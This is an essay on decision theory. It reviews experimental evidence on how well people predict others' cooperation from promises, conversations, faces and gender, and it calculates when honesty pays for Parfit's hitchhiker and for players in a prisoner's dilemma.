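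When someone promises to cooperate, a judge can watch how she does it. In the experiment by Reed and colleagues, players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than players who showed contempt. But a promise may also change what the speaker does. If she dislikes breaking her word, promising gives her a new reason to cooperate. When her partner then correctly predicts that she will cooperate, some of his success comes from the conversation's effect on her rather than from his reading of her character.

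Warning players about the game beforehand can't be the whole explanation for accurate predictions, since players in one announced game did not predict accurately, and two unannounced games gave some evidence of accuracy. In one of these, by DeSteno and colleagues, strangers who talked in person predicted each other better than strangers who chatted online. However, the experimenters did not try to hide the players' choices from each other, and all the players came from the same pool of students, so some may have behaved well to protect their reputations. In the other, only players who were generally trusting made accurate predictions.

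The length of the conversation explains little, since ten minutes were enough in Brosig's experiment but not in the small-talk one. Group size may matter more. The announced game in which prediction failed had the largest groups, so each player had less chance to study any one partner. The order of guessing and choosing may also matter. Reed's players guessed before they chose, so they had no choice of their own to defend, whereas the players who had made small talk chose first.

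These differences affect which results apply to which predictor. A driver who asks a hitchhiker whether he will pay is much like the players who exchanged promises. A landlord who chats with an applicant about the weather is closer to the students who made small talk, and if he predicts no better than they did, the applicant's real intentions won't affect how he treats her.

### Cues that work and cues that people use

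A cue is valid if it is connected with what people go on to do. Judges may overlook a valid cue, and they may rely on one that isn't valid. Manson and colleagues measured several features of their players and conversations, and compared each with the players' choices and with their guesses about each other:

| Feature | Connection with actual choices | Connection with players' guesses |
|---|---|---|
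| Growing up in a richer area | More cooperation | None found |
| The other person's good looks | More cooperation with that person | The third member of the group expected this |
| Psychopathic traits, such as callousness | Less cooperation with partners who interrupted or had little in common | Partners expected more cooperation |
| Crossing arms, leaning back, touching hands or face | None found | None found |

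The last two connections with guesses in the upper rows appeared only after the analysis controlled for a player's other choices or guesses, so they are less certain than the rest. Still, the result for psychopathic traits suggests that charm can mislead. People with these traits can make a good impression, and their partners apparently mistook it for a sign of cooperation.

The gestures in the bottom row had looked promising because, in the experiment by DeSteno and colleagues, people who made them more often were less generous, and people also expected less generosity from a robot that made them. But the researchers had picked these four gestures out of twelve because they fitted the data, which makes a chance result more likely. Crossed arms may also have been harder to interpret in Manson's conversations, which involved three people instead of two.

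Judgements based on faces alone have a similar problem. Efferson and Vogt (2013), in *Viewing men's faces does not lead to accurate predictions of trustworthiness*, photographed men who had played a game in which one player moves after the other. Raters looked at the photographs and guessed what the second movers had done. They were fairly accurate, but only because they assumed that second movers returned good treatment for good and bad for bad, which is general knowledge about people that doesn't require a photograph. Earlier studies had reported that men with wide faces behave less socially and that other people see them that way, which had made facial width look like a valid cue that people used.

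If a landlord rejects applicants because he dislikes their faces, and their faces have no connection with whether they pay, then an applicant's honesty makes no difference to whether she gets the flat. His prejudice can do great harm, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to abandon causal decision theory (CDT).

### A face, then a record

In *Better-than-chance Prediction of Cooperative Behaviour from First and Second Impressions*, Schniter and Shields compared what judges learn from appearances with what they learn from past conduct. They filmed 94 university students about to make choices in a repeated game. If both players chose "split", each received $5. If only one did, the other received $10, and if neither did, neither received anything. The game had at least two rounds, with a one-in-four chance of a third.

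Another 422 people, recruited online from around the world, guessed what every player had done and earned money for accurate guesses. Some saw only an identification number, while others saw the player's gender, a photograph, or a silent video of two or three seconds.

In the first round, 74.5% of the players cooperated. Across all four groups, the raters expected cooperation from 59.8% of cooperators and 55.2% of defectors. Their predictions were correct about 56% of the time, compared with about 54% by chance. A rater who always predicted cooperation would have been correct 74.5% of the time.

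Raters could have gained even this small advantage without reading anyone's character. Women cooperated 86.0% of the time and men 61.4%. Raters expected women to cooperate more often, though their estimates of 63.9% and 44.2% were too low. Suppose they had considered only gender, guessing "cooperate" at random for 63.9% of the women and 44.2% of the men. The reported percentages imply that 43 of 50 women and 27 of 44 men cooperated, so these raters would have recognised about 56% of cooperators and 50% of defectors. Their p and q would have differed by six percentage points, slightly more than the real raters' 4.6. Schniter and Shields also found no sign that photographs or videos helped in the first round beyond showing the player's gender.

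People don't always apply their beliefs about gender to individuals. In *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals*, Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994) found that both men and women trusted women more as a category, but did not use gender to predict what a particular person would do or to decide whether to play with them. The online raters may have relied on gender more because they had so little other information, and because they had just estimated how often each sex cooperated. Their beliefs about gender influenced their guesses most when they saw only a label, less with a photograph, and least with a video.

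When raters use gender to predict cooperation, their accuracy doesn't help someone deciding what kind of person to be. If a man who usually defects became a cooperator, he would still look like a man, so the raters would keep expecting less cooperation from him.

Before guessing about the second round, the raters learned what the player and his partner had done in the first. Accuracy rose in all four groups, including the one that saw only numbers. The raters who saw photographs or videos now did better than the others. It may be easier to judge from someone's face how he will react to being cheated than whether he will cheat first.

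Some of these players may have cooperated in the first round only to protect their records, because a second round was certain to follow. Cooperation fell to 53.2% in the second round, although some of the drop must have come from players who were retaliating. A rater who correctly picked out players protecting their records would not have found people who cooperate when it no longer benefits them.

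### Small and large temptations

The hitchhiker does better as a payer when p(B − c) > qB, where B is the value of the lift and c the fare. Dividing by pB turns this into

c/B < 1 − q/p

The right-hand side is the largest share of the benefit worth giving up to be trusted. It is about 23% with rates of 75% and 58%, which fit the announced games, and about 8% with the rates of 59.8% and 55.2% from first impressions. For the students who made small talk, it is about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

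Suppose that one driver judges a hitchhiker after a conversation in which he promises to pay, and that another judges him at a glance. In each cell below, the payer's average comes first and the non-payer's second:

| Value of lift and fare | Driver who talks to him | Driver who glances at him |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 lift, $100 fare | $1,050, $870 | $837, $828 |
| $1,500 lift, $1,000 fare | $375, $870 | $299, $828 |
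| $1,000,000 rescue, $1,000 fare | $749,250, $580,000 | $597,402, $552,000 |

When the fare is small compared with the benefit of the lift, honesty is worth having even if the driver is a poor judge. When the fare is two-thirds of the benefit, the non-payer does much better with either driver. Between these extremes, the uncertainty in the combined odds ratio matters. If p stays at 75%, the largest fare at which honesty is worthwhile for a $1,500 lift ranges from about $120 to about $590 across the odds ratio's interval.

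A cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma is worse off than the hitchhiker, because she loses something when she trusts the wrong person. Suppose the payoffs are those that Frank, Gilovich and Regan used, and each player's partner cooperates if and only if he expects cooperation. If p is the chance that he expects it from a cooperator and q the chance that he expects it from a defector, a cooperator averages 2p dollars and a defector averages 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Cooperating is better only if p exceeds q by more than 50 percentage points. When p is 75% and q is 58%, the difference is 17 points, and the cooperator averages $1.50 to the defector's $2.16. The selfish subjects that Fehr and Fischbacher describe could earn more than cooperators in this way.

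Such weak evidence would rarely affect whom people trusted in Frank's population model either. With the joint-venture payoffs used earlier, an honest person whose guesses were right at these rates would act on them only if between about 44% and 63% of people were honest. She would trust nobody if fewer were honest, and everybody if more were.

Soares is therefore right that even a weak correlation can cause trouble for a causal agent, but how much depends on the stakes. If someone could keep most of the value of a stranger's trust by cheating, the measured accuracy is far too low to make honesty the more profitable disposition. Soares also notes that people usually get to know each other before making big decisions, such as whom to hire or live with. They may judge each other better by then than after half an hour in a laboratory, but they also have each other's past actions to go on.

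### Fixed traits and unfinished reasoning

A judge can predict a person's choice better than chance without knowing anything about how that person reasons. In the small-talk experiment, over 90% of players made the same choice towards both partners, which suggests that most of them had a general inclination to cooperate or defect. A judge who could detect that inclination could predict their choices. Newcomb's predictor has the harder task of foreseeing the result of deliberation that the agent hasn't finished.

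None of these experiments separates the two abilities. The players made one kind of choice at one level of temptation, usually soon after the judges had seen them. An experimenter could separate the abilities by letting two people talk, asking each to predict the other's choice, and then secretly raising the reward for defecting from $3 to $30 for some of the players. A judge who understood how a player weighed money against loyalty might be able to tell which of the friendly players would defect for the larger sum, while a judge who had detected only general friendliness couldn't.

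The players' reasons for cooperating are also unknown. A causal agent cooperates if she cares enough about her partner, hates breaking promises or suspects that news of her choice will get around the campus. All such people count as cooperators in the results, and judges who recognise them are detecting concerns that CDT allows. To show that causal agents do worse because of how they decide, an experiment would have to compare people who want the same things and differ only in whether they would keep a promise that no longer benefits them.

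The hitchhiker must also choose later than any of these players, and in very different circumstances. He promises sincerely while he is frightened, then decides whether to pay when he is safe and at the cash machine. No experiment described here tried to measure whether strangers can tell from a sincere man's face that he will change his mind.
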